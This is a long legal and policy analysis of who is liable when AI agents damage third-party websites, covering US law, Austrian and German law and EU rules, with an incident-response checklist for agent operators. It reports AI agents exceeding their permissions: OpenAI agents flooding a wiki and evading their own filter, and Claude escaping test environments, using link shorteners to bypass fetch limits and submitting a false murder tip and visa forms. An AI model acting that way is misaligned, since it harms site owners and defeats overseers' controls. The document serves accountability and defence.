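When Brightwell runs 400 agents for its own tests, the surveyor who owns the weather forum can sue Brightwell in all its roles. Liability is harder to assign when Ines runs an agent on Brightwell's model. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt after the Perplexity ruling that a person does the accessing, and the challenge is "figuring out which person."

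The ruling suggests that Ines is liable, since her computer visited the forum at her request. But she asked only for rainfall figures and may not have known that the agent could post, so she may not have intended or knowingly caused anything unlawful. Brightwell supplied the model's output but did not contact the forum. Possibly neither of them is liable under the hacking laws.

Ines and Brightwell could both be liable for negligence if the surveyor got past the rule on economic loss. Ines left an agent with posting tools running while she slept. Brightwell might have known from earlier incidents that its model tended to leave notes on public sites, and sold access without a warning. The CFAA doesn't allow lawsuits over negligent software design, so a claim that Brightwell built its model carelessly would have to rest on state law.

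Suppose the flood cost the surveyor $9,000, and a jury found Ines 70% at fault and Brightwell 30%. Their shares would be $6,300 and $2,700, but under California's rules on shared fault, each can be liable for the whole economic loss. If Ines has no money, the surveyor could collect all $9,000 from Brightwell, which would then have to pursue Ines for her share. The surveyor therefore has good reason to look for evidence against Brightwell even if Ines was more careless.

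A firm that sells a finished agent, unlike one that only supplies the model, chose the agent's tools and may be able to see what it posts. If the agent also runs on the firm's servers, the firm can't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most, which was that its agent did not run on its own servers. The firm's contract may require the customer to cover any losses. That can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't bind the surveyor, who never signed it.

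### When someone sues the site owner

A site owner may also be sued, for example if an agent accuses a named person of fraud on the forum. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives the owner broad protection through a hosting immunity, a rule that shields a site owner from liability for what others post, within stated conditions. Courts may not treat the owner as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The owner generally keeps this protection after receiving a complaint about a post, even if the post stays up.

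Another part of Section 230 protects forum owners who remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. A forum owner can therefore delete a batch of suspected agent posts without much fear of being sued by people whose posts the owner deleted by mistake.

The immunity doesn't block federal criminal charges, so an owner who knowingly helps someone control a botnet can't rely on it. It also doesn't cover intellectual property claims or certain claims about sex trafficking and the privacy of communications. For copyright, a separate law protects owners who promptly remove infringing posts after a proper notice, but only if they have registered a contact with the US Copyright Office. Registration is cheap and worth doing before agents flood the site with posts, because agents that store material there may copy whole documents.

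Section 230's immunity covers only information provided by "another information content provider", which the statute defines as a person or entity responsible, at least in part, for creating or developing the information. An agent is neither a person nor an entity, so someone suing over an agent's post could argue that the post has no provider and the immunity doesn't apply.

That argument is likely to fail. The operator set the agent running and is at least partly responsible for what it produces, even without having chosen the words. The surveyor doesn't need to identify the operator to claim the immunity, since courts regularly apply it to anonymous posts. The surveyor also did less than the operator to create the post, so it would be odd to hold the surveyor responsible because the operator used a machine.

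The answer changes if the site owner supplies the agent. If the surveyor adds an AI assistant to answer members' questions in the forum, and it invents a criminal record for a local builder, the surveyor is at least partly responsible for creating the statement. During the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the immunity, but the court decided the case without ruling on this. Owners who rewrite or summarise agents' posts can also become responsible for whatever they add.

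The immunity can leave the person an agent attacks with nobody to sue. When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, the company hosting the blog would probably have been immune to a defamation claim, and the operator was anonymous. Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a judge to order the host to hand over its records, but that takes money and time, and the records may lead only to a false name.

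### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a person who causes harm has to pay for it even if they took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to some defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A liability law like those senators have suggested could extend the rule to damage caused by AI agents.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's lawsuit of June 1 includes strict liability and negligence among its ten counts. That case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. A site owner suing over an agent's posts would have a harder time, because existing doctrine mostly covers injury and property damage. Legislators would probably have to extend it to cover clean-up costs.

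Supporters of strict liability can argue that carelessness is hard to prove, because the operator holds the instructions, the logs and the record of what its staff knew, while the site owner has only some strange posts and an access log. Under strict liability, the site owner would not need most of the operator's evidence. The cost would also fall on the operator, which can run fewer agents or keep them away from old wikis. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes a similar point about fairness, objecting to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

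There is also an economic argument that negligence law can lead a company to run too many agents. Suppose one agent's work for a night is worth $3 to Brightwell and causes an average of $5 in clean-up costs on other people's sites, despite all reasonable care. Under negligence law, Brightwell owes nothing because it was careful. If it runs 400 agents, it gains $1,200 and leaves others with $2,000 in costs. If it had to pay those costs, it would lose $800 and do better to cancel the run or find a safer way to do the work.

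Opponents of strict liability could add a public benefit to this example. If the agents' research also gives the public $4 of benefit per agent that Brightwell can't charge for, each agent produces $7 of value and $5 of harm. Strict liability would then stop a run whose benefits exceed its harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a broader version of this argument in an October 2026 interview. According to Greig, he said people should tolerate some harm in return for what AI can do for them. But people can accept some harm and still require the company to pay for it. A company could keep running useful agents and compensate the wikis they damage if the benefits it can charge for are large enough.

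The objection about small operators is harder to answer. A large AI company can insure itself or easily pay a $9,000 claim. Ines can't, and a rule that made her pay for every unexpected post might stop hobbyists from running agents. If the rule covered developers too, companies might stop releasing models that anyone can download, since they couldn't monitor or switch off each copy. Legislators could limit strict liability to organisations that run large numbers of agents, but the surveyor would still have to prove that Ines was careless.

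Under strict liability, site owners would still have to show whose agents caused the damage. Wikimedia, for example, would still have to show how much of the May outage came from OpenAI. A narrower reform might help more in such cases. If a site owner showed that an operator's agents were probably on the site, the operator would have to produce its logs or be presumed to have caused the damage. This would give operators a reason to keep logs, because an operator with good records could clear itself quickly.

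An individual can sue for up to $12,500 in California's small claims courts without a lawyer, which would cover most clean-ups of a hobby site. But under current law, the owner of a small wiki would have to argue about authorization, knowledge and economic loss against a company with a legal department. A simple rule that the operator pays reasonable clean-up costs would suit small claims courts much better, even if legislators still required proof of fault for larger claims.

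## Who is liable under European law

DseWiki runs on Helmut Leitner's server in Graz, Austria, so its owner could look to European law before trying a court in California. A court that can hear the claim may still have to apply another country's law. An Austrian court may have to apply German law, for example, and a Californian court Austrian law.

### Which country's law applies

Courts in every EU country except Denmark use the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II, to decide which country's law applies to harm outside a contract. Under Article 4(1), they apply the law of the country "in which the damage occurs", regardless of where the act took place or where its indirect consequences follow. It therefore matters little that OpenAI is American or where its agents' computers were. The agents changed pages on a server in Graz, so Austrian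 law would probably apply.

The moderator's lost evenings complicate this if the moderator lives in Germany and deleted the pages from there. OpenAI could call those hours an indirect consequence of damage in Graz, which Rome II disregards. A recital in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, supports this argument because it refers to the country where the property was damaged. The moderator could reply that the agents damaged hardly any property, and that the lost time in Germany was the damage. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, because only the state of the server caused the lost hours.

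A server's location is a poorer guide to which country's law applies when the site's owner rents space from a cloud provider and doesn't know which country the data is in. A court might then look at where the owner runs the site. If both sides live in the same country, its law normally applies wherever the server is. Rome II doesn't cover defamation or privacy, so each country has its own rules for deciding which law applies to them.

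### Which court could hear the claim

Suppose Ines, the hobbyist with the rainfall agent, lives in Munich and her agent floods a wiki in Graz. Under the EU's Brussels I regulation, the wiki's owner can sue her in Munich, where she lives, or in Graz, where the harm occurred. If the claim is for €5,000 or less, the owner can use a simplified procedure for claims between EU countries, which uses standard forms and doesn't require a lawyer.

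An American defendant is harder to sue, because Brussels I mostly leaves such cases to national rules. Austria's general rule for harmful acts lets a claimant sue in the place where the defendant acted, and covers only injury, loss of liberty and damage to physical objects. The owner of DseWiki would probably have to show that OpenAI has assets in Austria worth a reasonable share of the claim. Austria's Supreme Court can assign a case to an Austrian court if suing abroad would be impossible or unreasonable, but California's courts are open to foreigners.

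German courts also accept cases over harm that occurred in Germany, so the owner of a wiki hosted there could probably sue OpenAI in those courts. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which deals with European customers, would be easier to sue in either country, but nothing public shows that it ran the agents.

If the owner wins in Austria, they might need an American court to enforce the judgment, and that court could refuse if the company's assets in Austria were the only basis for suing there. For a claim of this size, suing in California from the start may be simpler. Rome II doesn't bind Californian judges, who would use their own rules to choose between Austrian and Californian law.

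### Damages for carelessness

Under section 1295 of Austria's General Civil Code, people must compensate for harm they cause through their own fault. The site owner must prove the harm, its cause, unlawful conduct and fault, which includes carelessness. Experts must meet the standard of their profession. A court would therefore ask whether a competent security engineer would have relied on OpenAI's filter, knowing that some old websites save changes sent through requests meant for fetching pages.

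Unlawfulness is the bigger obstacle because, outside a contract, Austrian courts mainly protect rights such as property and health and seldom compensate purely financial loss. Section 823 of Germany's Civil Code has much the same effect, so the owner of a hobby site faces the same problem as under California's economic loss rule.

The owner could argue that the flood of pages was property damage. Austria's code defines a "thing" broadly enough to include intangible items. Germany's code covers only physical objects, although German courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that stored it. The agents altered existing data when they replaced DseWiki's front page, but the thousands of pages they created only took up space. Most of the moderator's work was deleting those pages, and that work is the hardest part to describe as property damage.

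A claim is also harder because Leitner provides the server but the moderator spent evenings on the clean-up, and courts normally compensate only the person whose right the defendant infringed. Austrian law makes an exception if an arrangement has merely shifted the owner's loss to somebody else. Leitner and the moderator could try to avoid the problem by assigning any claims to one of them.

Even a successful claim might bring in little. If a court accepted 40 hours of repair work at €30 an hour, the damages would be €1,200. Both countries reduce damages when the injured party contributed to the harm, so if the court attributed a quarter of the harm to the outdated software, €900 would remain. The losing side in Austria normally pays the winner's legal costs, which could easily exceed the damages.

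DseWiki's owner has time to consider the risk. In Austria, the time limit to bring a claim is generally three years from when the injured party learns of the damage and who caused it. That would be September 2029 if the period began with OpenAI's confirmation. In Germany, the three years generally run from the end of the year in which the injured party learned both facts.

An owner can also ask a court to order an operator to stop interfering with property. The owner doesn't have to prove fault, but does have to show a risk that the interference will happen or happen again. DseWiki's password makes that risk harder to show.

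### Whether an agent counts as a helper

Companies have long been liable for some of the harm their helpers do. Under section 1315 of the Austrian code, someone who uses an unfit helper, or one they know to be dangerous, must pay for harm the helper causes while working for them. Under Germany's section 831, an employer is liable for harm a helper unlawfully causes while doing a task, unless the employer proves that it chose and supervised the helper carefully. Both countries hold companies to stricter rules when they use helpers to perform a contract, but DseWiki had no contract with OpenAI.

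These provisions are about people. A court could extend them to software by analogy, reasoning that a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing a clerk with an AI agent. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended something similar for technology that a company uses as it would use human helpers. The objection is that judges would have to define an "unfit" program, when they can already ask whether the company ran it carelessly. The question is unsettled in both countries.

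If an Austrian court accepted the analogy, one bad post would rarely show that an agent was unfit. Thousands of edits by agents over several weeks would be much better evidence that they shouldn't have been working unsupervised. The analogy would help a site owner more in Germany, because the operator would have to prove that it had taken care, using records that only it holds. The site owner would still have to overcome the limits on claims for financial loss.

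### Whose intent counts in a computer crime

Criminal law offers a way around those limits. In Austria and Germany, an owner may be able to recover purely financial loss when someone breaks a statute meant to protect people in the owner's position. The two countries define the main computer offences similarly, and some of the agents' acts fit those definitions, at least outwardly.

| Offence | Austria | Germany | What happened on DseWiki |
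|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Getting past a specific security measure, for purposes such as obtaining protected personal data or causing harm | Getting past protection to reach specially secured data | Little to get past, because anybody could edit |
| Altering data | Harming someone by changing, deleting or suppressing data without the right to do so | Unlawfully changing, deleting or suppressing data | Agents replaced the front page nine times |
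| Disrupting a system | Seriously disrupting a computer system, including by sending it data | Substantially disrupting data processing that is important to someone else | The moderator was overwhelmed, but no report shows that the server was |

According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the agents deceived the site's security systems. That would matter for the access offence, but they mainly evaded a filter that OpenAI had built around them, which is different from getting past a barrier that the wiki's owner built to keep them out. Their attempts at cross-site scripting are closer to the offence.

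All these offences require intent. Under Austrian law, a person acts intentionally if they seriously believe a result is possible and accept it. A prosecutor therefore wouldn't need to prove that anybody at OpenAI wanted the edits, but somebody must have believed they were possible and accepted that. An agent can't commit a crime, however deliberate its messages look. Austria can punish a company for an intentional offence only if a manager or employee acted intentionally. Germany has no corporate criminal liability in the strict sense, but authorities can fine a company for offences by its managers.

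The public evidence doesn't identify such a person. Sydney Von Arx considered it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted the agents to do this, according to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026). The same report says OpenAI's managers knew of the episode for weeks before it became public without disclosing it, but their silence afterwards doesn't prove what anyone accepted while the agents were posting. The company denied claims that its lawyers had advised against investigating.

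A prosecutor would do better to ask who knew in June and what they did next. The main flood ended quickly, which counts against intent, as it does under the American hacking laws. The July edits would look worse if someone had restarted the agents while accepting that they might write on the wiki again. Leitner declined to tell Satter and Seetharaman whether he had contacted the authorities. OpenAI had not contacted him by September 9.

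If no person knew or accepted that the agents would write on the wiki, there is probably no computer crime. The wiki's owner can still succeed in a claim for carelessness, because people decided to start the agents behind a weak filter, but the limits on recovering financial loss apply to that claim.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026, but only to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after that date. The agents wrote on DseWiki between May and July, so the directive can't cover them.

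The 1985 directive is little help, because it was written for physical goods and doesn't cover lost data as such. It will remain relevant for some time, though. If a company sells an agent in November 2026 and the agent wrecks a hobby forum in 2027, the 1985 rules will generally apply, unless a substantial modification has made the agent a new product.

Even under the new rules, OpenAI would have a defence if it proved that it had neither placed the agents on the market nor put them into service. A company places a product on the EU market by first supplying it there in the course of business, even free of charge. Agents still in training have no customers, so OpenAI wouldn't have supplied them to anyone. A company can put a product into service by using it commercially in the EU before selling it. The owner could argue that OpenAI did this when its agents worked on a European website. This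 argument seems weak, because OpenAI was using the agents to develop a model, and visiting an Austrian site from a computer outside the EU may not count as use in the EU.

The type of damage would be another obstacle to a claim. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, and adding new pages full of links does neither. It also excludes data used for professional purposes. A volunteer runs DseWiki as a hobby, but the wiki is about software development, and some readers probably used it at work. The directive doesn't make clear whose use counts. The front page could also be restored from the wiki's history, and according to a recital, data loss doesn't automatically cause financial loss if the victim can recover the data at no cost.

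The directive fits a different incident much better. Suppose Ines buys a finished agent, in a version first sold in 2027, and a defect makes it delete ten years of rainfall records from the surveyor's hobby forum. The surveyor can sue the manufacturer without having bought anything from it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the surveyor may be able to sue its importer or European representative. Only individuals can claim, so a university or foundation couldn't. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include much of the agent software that hobbyists install.

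### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left open

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, after governments and Parliament had made no progress towards agreement. National law therefore still governs those claims, including what the owner must prove and what evidence the operator must hand over.

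The proposal would have made causation easier to prove. If DseWiki's owner had proved that an operator was careless, a court could in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused the agent's behaviour, unless the operator disproved it. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence, but only about AI systems in the AI Act's high-risk categories, such as those used in hiring. An agent that looks up wage statistics probably isn't in any of those categories. The owner would still have had to prove carelessness and a recoverable loss.

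Access to logs remains the largest gap. The new Product Liability Directive lets courts order disclosure in product claims, but not in ordinary claims for carelessness. Austrian and German courts can order a party to produce particular documents, but their powers are much narrower than those of American courts. A US federal law offers a partial way around this by letting American courts order a company in their district to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit. DseWiki's owner could therefore ask a federal judge in California for OpenAI's logs and use them in Austria, though the owner would have to pay lawyers in both countries.

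### The Munich ruling on AI summaries

In 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. Techdirt, relaying The Decoder's account, reports that the judges treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements", unlike ordinary search results.

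The court's two main reasons were that the system had rewritten and evaluated the search results in its own words and structure, and that its output contained accusations found on none of the linked pages. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court didn't accept that this was their responsibility. It also gave the summaries little protection as free speech, since an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's conviction.

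Part of this reasoning would apply to an agent's post on somebody else's site, because an agent also composes new text and its operator can't point to another author. If an agent in Germany published an attack like the one on the programmer Scott Shambaugh, a court could treat the agent's false statements as the operator's own, even if the operator hadn't read them.

But Google published the summaries on its own page, under its own name, as a service to the public. An agent posts on someone else's forum, often under an invented name, and its operator may never have meant to publish anything. Google was also the developer, operator and site owner, so the court didn't need to choose among those roles. If Ines's agent invents a criminal record for a builder, the ruling doesn't settle whether the statement counts as hers or as that of Brightwell, which developed the model. Ines is the more plausible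 publisher because her agent submitted the post, although she had less influence over its wording than Brightwell did.

The ruling is reassuring for the surveyor unless the forum generates its own AI text, because storing an agent's post is more like listing a search result than writing a summary. If the surveyor installs a tool that summarises each discussion, and a summary contains an accusation that nobody in the discussion made, the surveyor is in much the same position as Google.

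The ruling is a limited precedent. It comes from a regional court, Google said it would appeal, and a German injunction doesn't require fault, so a claim for damages would have to prove more. It also has little bearing on DseWiki, where agents mostly posted links and statistics. The security writer Bruce Schneier expects that this kind of liability could make many uses of agents unprofitable, and he accepts that because he thinks companies should stand by what their agents say. Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt, worries that no company can guarantee correct answers and that some might leave countries that follow the court.

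### What a site owner must do under the Digital Services Act

A European site owner's main protection is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under its hosting exemption, the owner isn't liable for a user's post as long as the owner doesn't know it is illegal. Once the owner learns that it is, they must promptly remove it or block access to it. Unlike Section 230 in the United States, the exemption can therefore end after a complaint.

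Most of the posts on DseWiki wouldn't have triggered this duty, because "illegal content" means content that breaks EU or national law. A false accusation against a named person, a stolen password or a copied book might break the law, but a wage figure for Nevada doesn't. The owner may delete legal posts too, but has no legal deadline to do it.

The exemption depends on the owner having a fairly neutral role, so approval queues carry a risk. A moderator who reads a plainly illegal post and publishes it can't later claim not to have known. Checking posts in good faith doesn't by itself remove the exemption, and the DSA bars governments from requiring a host to monitor everything. A queue is still worthwhile during a flood of posts, but its moderator should reject unread posts rather than approve them in bulk.

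Suppose a reader emails DseWiki's moderator about a page where an agent accuses a builder in Graz of fraud. The moderator should take these steps:

1. Confirm receipt of the notice without undue delay, if it includes an email address.
2. Read the page and the reader's explanation. A notice creates knowledge only if a careful host can see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. An unsupported claim that the page is false may not be enough, whereas a court judgment clearing the builder probably would be.
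3. If the page is illegal, save a private copy as evidence and remove it promptly from public view, including the old versions in its history. The DSA doesn't set a number of hours.
4. Tell the reader what the decision was and how to challenge it.
5. Give the poster the reasons, if the site has their contact details. An agent that posts without registering usually leaves none.
6. Tell the police if the post raises a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

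Agents may have copied the page elsewhere on the wiki, as they did in June. The reader's notice doesn't oblige the moderator to search thousands of other pages. But a court can order a host to find and remove identical copies, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 in an Austrian politician's case against Facebook. Searching for one distinctive sentence is quick, so a sensible moderator would do it without an order.

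Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million needn't publish yearly moderation reports, run an internal complaints system or give priority to officially recognised reporters of illegal content. They still need a public contact address, clear posting rules and a way for people to report illegal posts. They must also explain removals to users whose contact details they have. Deceptive mass advertising is exempt from this last duty, but the exemption may not cover posts by agents that advertise nothing. A forum that collects email addresses should therefore prepare a standard explanation before deleting agents' posts in bulk.

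DseWiki may not fall under the DSA, because the law covers services "normally provided for remuneration". Courts interpret this broadly, and advertising can be enough, but a volunteer's wiki with no income might not qualify. Its owner would then not have the DSA's duties, but would also lose the exemption, and liability would depend on national law. Following the six steps takes little effort and offers protection in either case.

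Leitner, unlike the wiki's owner, hosts the whole site. If a notice reaches him first, he can usually pass it to the owner, who can remove one page without shutting down the rest. If the owner doesn't respond and the content is clearly illegal, Leitner may have to act himself to keep his exemption.

### What came of the EU inquiry

European officials began with the more serious break-ins. Foo reported on July 31, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was talking to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the requirement that providers of the most advanced models manage the risk of losing control of them.

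On September 7, three days after the DseWiki story broke, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report and said "We're looking into it", according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). Regnier didn't announce formal proceedings, although headlines called this a probe or an investigation.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that the cases concerned OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had entered three outside organisations. The DseWiki case was not among them.

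Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act reaches these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes a test as one put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the exemption stops protecting a company once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official cited the Hugging Face breach, which affected customers in the EU, as an example.

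That argument is harder to make for DseWiki. The agents did affect a site in the EU, but a dormant hobby wiki has no customers and almost no role in a market. The posting also ended a month before the AI Office could enforce the rules, although the rules had applied since August 2025. Scannell's reading fits the text of the exemption more simply. But under it, a company could disrupt any number of outside websites without being covered by the Act, as long as its agents were still in training.

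By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but none of the fine would go to a wiki's owner. A published finding that OpenAI had assessed its risks badly could still be useful evidence of carelessness in an Austrian court.

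## What those who run agents should do before, during and after an incident

The owner of a small wiki would usually spend more on suing over a clean-up than they would recover, so they depend heavily on what the agent operator does voluntarily. The checklist below is for anyone whose agents can reach the public web, from Ines with one agent to a company with thousands. Most of the steps respond to something that went wrong in 2026.

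### Before a run

1. List the sites that the agents may change, and let them only read the rest. Sending a form, creating a short link and uploading a file all count as changes. A list of forbidden actions is less safe because it is easy to leave one out. In one test, Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.
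2. Enforce the list outside the model, and make the run stop if a safeguard is missing. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August after practice environments failed to load.
3. Rehearse with vague or badly written tasks. Bri Frost of the company Cloud Range gives this advice in Muncaster (2026), *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*. The rehearsal should show whether the agent works around restrictions and whether it asks a person when a task takes it beyond its permissions.
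4. Make the agents' traffic identifiable, in internal tests too. Signed requests are best, but even an honest label would have told DseWiki's moderator whose agents were posting.
5. Put a contact address in the label, and have somebody read the messages every day. A volunteer who finds 400 new pages in an evening can't wait a week for a reply.
6. Name at least two people who can stop the run at any hour, and have each of them try it. TomWikiAssist's kill switch worked once and then failed. Ines has no colleague to call, so she should set a time limit and not leave an agent with posting tools running overnight.

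### While the agents are running

The operator should count the changes its agents make on outside sites and keep that count separate from their task scores. An agent that copied a wage figure from DseWiki may have looked successful to whoever scored its answers.

Writing down the conditions for stopping a run before it starts helps, because staff who have to decide during the run may want to see the results first. For agents that should only read, one saved change on an outside site is enough to stop the run. For agents with permission to post, the conditions could include using somebody else's passcode, restoring text that a moderator deleted, or posting twice as often as planned.

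Anthropic has automated part of this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a good model for a stopping rule, but a monitor built to catch escapes could easily miss a polite message in an ordinary web form, so the operator also needs a simpler check that counts form submissions and edits.

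When an operator sees a sign that a run should be stopped, it should stop every run with the same task or tools, including those that seem to be working properly. Agents posted on DseWiki again on July 1, nine days after the main flood of posts ended.

### After the run stops

The operator should tell the site owner about the incident within a day, even if nobody yet knows why the agents did what they did. The message should list the affected pages and accounts, the times and network addresses, and any passcodes or personal data that the agents used or published. With that list, the owner can undo thousands of edits at once instead of searching for each one. If the operator waits several weeks, the owner may no longer have the access log. An operator who can't reach the owner can usually contact the site's host instead.

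The operator should also explain privately how the agents got in. In its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in other people's software, OpenAI prefers security email addresses and private reports on GitHub, and avoids public trackers by default. This makes sense for an old wiki too, because a public description would let others use the same flaw before anyone repaired it. The operator should not send its agents back to delete their own posts without the site owner's consent, because that would be a second round of unapproved changes and could destroy evidence.

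Operators need to keep records for longer than they might expect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered outside systems. The company later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have had no record of the January case by August. Ines can keep her records by saving her agent's log to a disk.

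Next, the operator should publish what happened, including enough distinctive text that other site owners can search their own sites for it. It should also let outsiders examine the records without restricting them too tightly. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research but limited their review to roughly one week of activity and gave them only a few days in its offices. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access, which may make them reluctant to criticise it.

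The last step is to repair the damage under the owner's direction, or to pay for the repair.

### How OpenAI handled the wiki

The table counts the days from the first known visit to DseWiki by an OpenAI address.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| June 21 | An OpenAI address opened the wiki | 0 |
| August 31 | OpenAI's reply to Congress mentioned earlier activity in May and June, without naming the wiki | 71 |
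| September 4 | Reuters reported the matter | 75 |
| September 9 | Leitner, the wiki's host, said OpenAI had not been in touch | 80 |
| September 16 | OpenAI published its reporting framework | 87 |
| September 26 | OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations | 97 |

OpenAI did best at stopping the agents and worst at telling the people affected. The main flood ended within a day of that first visit, but DseWiki's moderator then spent about five weeks deleting pages. OpenAI could probably have listed those pages from its own records, and emailing the moderator that list in June would have saved most of the work.

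OpenAI had a second opportunity to disclose the earlier activity when it replied to Congress. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked whether the company knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face break-in. According to DeGraff's chronology in Cornelißen, they received three pages, with the earlier activity in a single footnote. The footnote gave no indication that a volunteer in Europe had been cleaning up after OpenAI's agents. Ryan later said the company had refused to answer their questions.

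Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees. A spokesperson also said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. As reported, neither denial covers executives outside the legal department.

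OpenAI's main defence is that the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment. The company had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and followed the usual procedure for one. SiliconANGLE reports that the wiki case seemed to be another example of behaviour OpenAI had already described in research on its coding agents and in safety notes for GPT-5.6. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes a company post saying it was "past time for us to define standards".

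This is a fair explanation for not publishing a report at once, because companies have established procedures for break-ins but had nothing comparable for a model that leaves notes on a wiki. Still, OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to email the website's host. Its agents had also found a flaw in DseWiki's software, which Leitner supplies. OpenAI had announced its policy on flaws in other people's software a year earlier, in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), so it had a procedure for telling Leitner even if it saw the agents' behaviour as a research finding.

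### What OpenAI now promises

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out with reports on six other cases. Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. If reviewers decide against disclosure, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, set out its three tracks:

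- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI will report publicly within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it will report within 12 business days;
- cases that need a larger investigation, for which the process will take longer.

If the framework had existed in June and staff had opened a case on Monday, June 22, the 12-day deadline would have fallen around July 8, two months before the Reuters story. But OpenAI says the slower track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. A wiki full of agents' notes involves at least one third party, so the case might well have had no fixed deadline. OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, which is probably the most useful part of the framework for a site owner. The company could improve the framework by promising to contact affected owners within a day on either track.

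The framework is voluntary. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes the framework will inform shared standards and regulation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and wants the law to require disclosure. Axios reported that Thomas Larsen, who helped write the first report on the wiki, said OpenAI should have reported the case immediately.

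### Anthropic's report of October 9

Anthropic's agents made some similar mistakes, which the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. OpenAI's agents had also used link shorteners.

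The false murder tip is the clearest example of harm from a single post. On July 18, the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the site gave no description. The police found the message only after Anthropic told them about it on October 7. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic says its cases had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia this was partly luck, because a detective might have spent days on the tip if it had reached investigators.

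The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Going by the dates, it lasted 81 days, about as long as the 80 days between OpenAI's first visit to the wiki and Leitner's statement that nobody had contacted him. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because its 81 days include the time before it discovered the tip, but a daily count of submitted forms would have revealed the tip in July.

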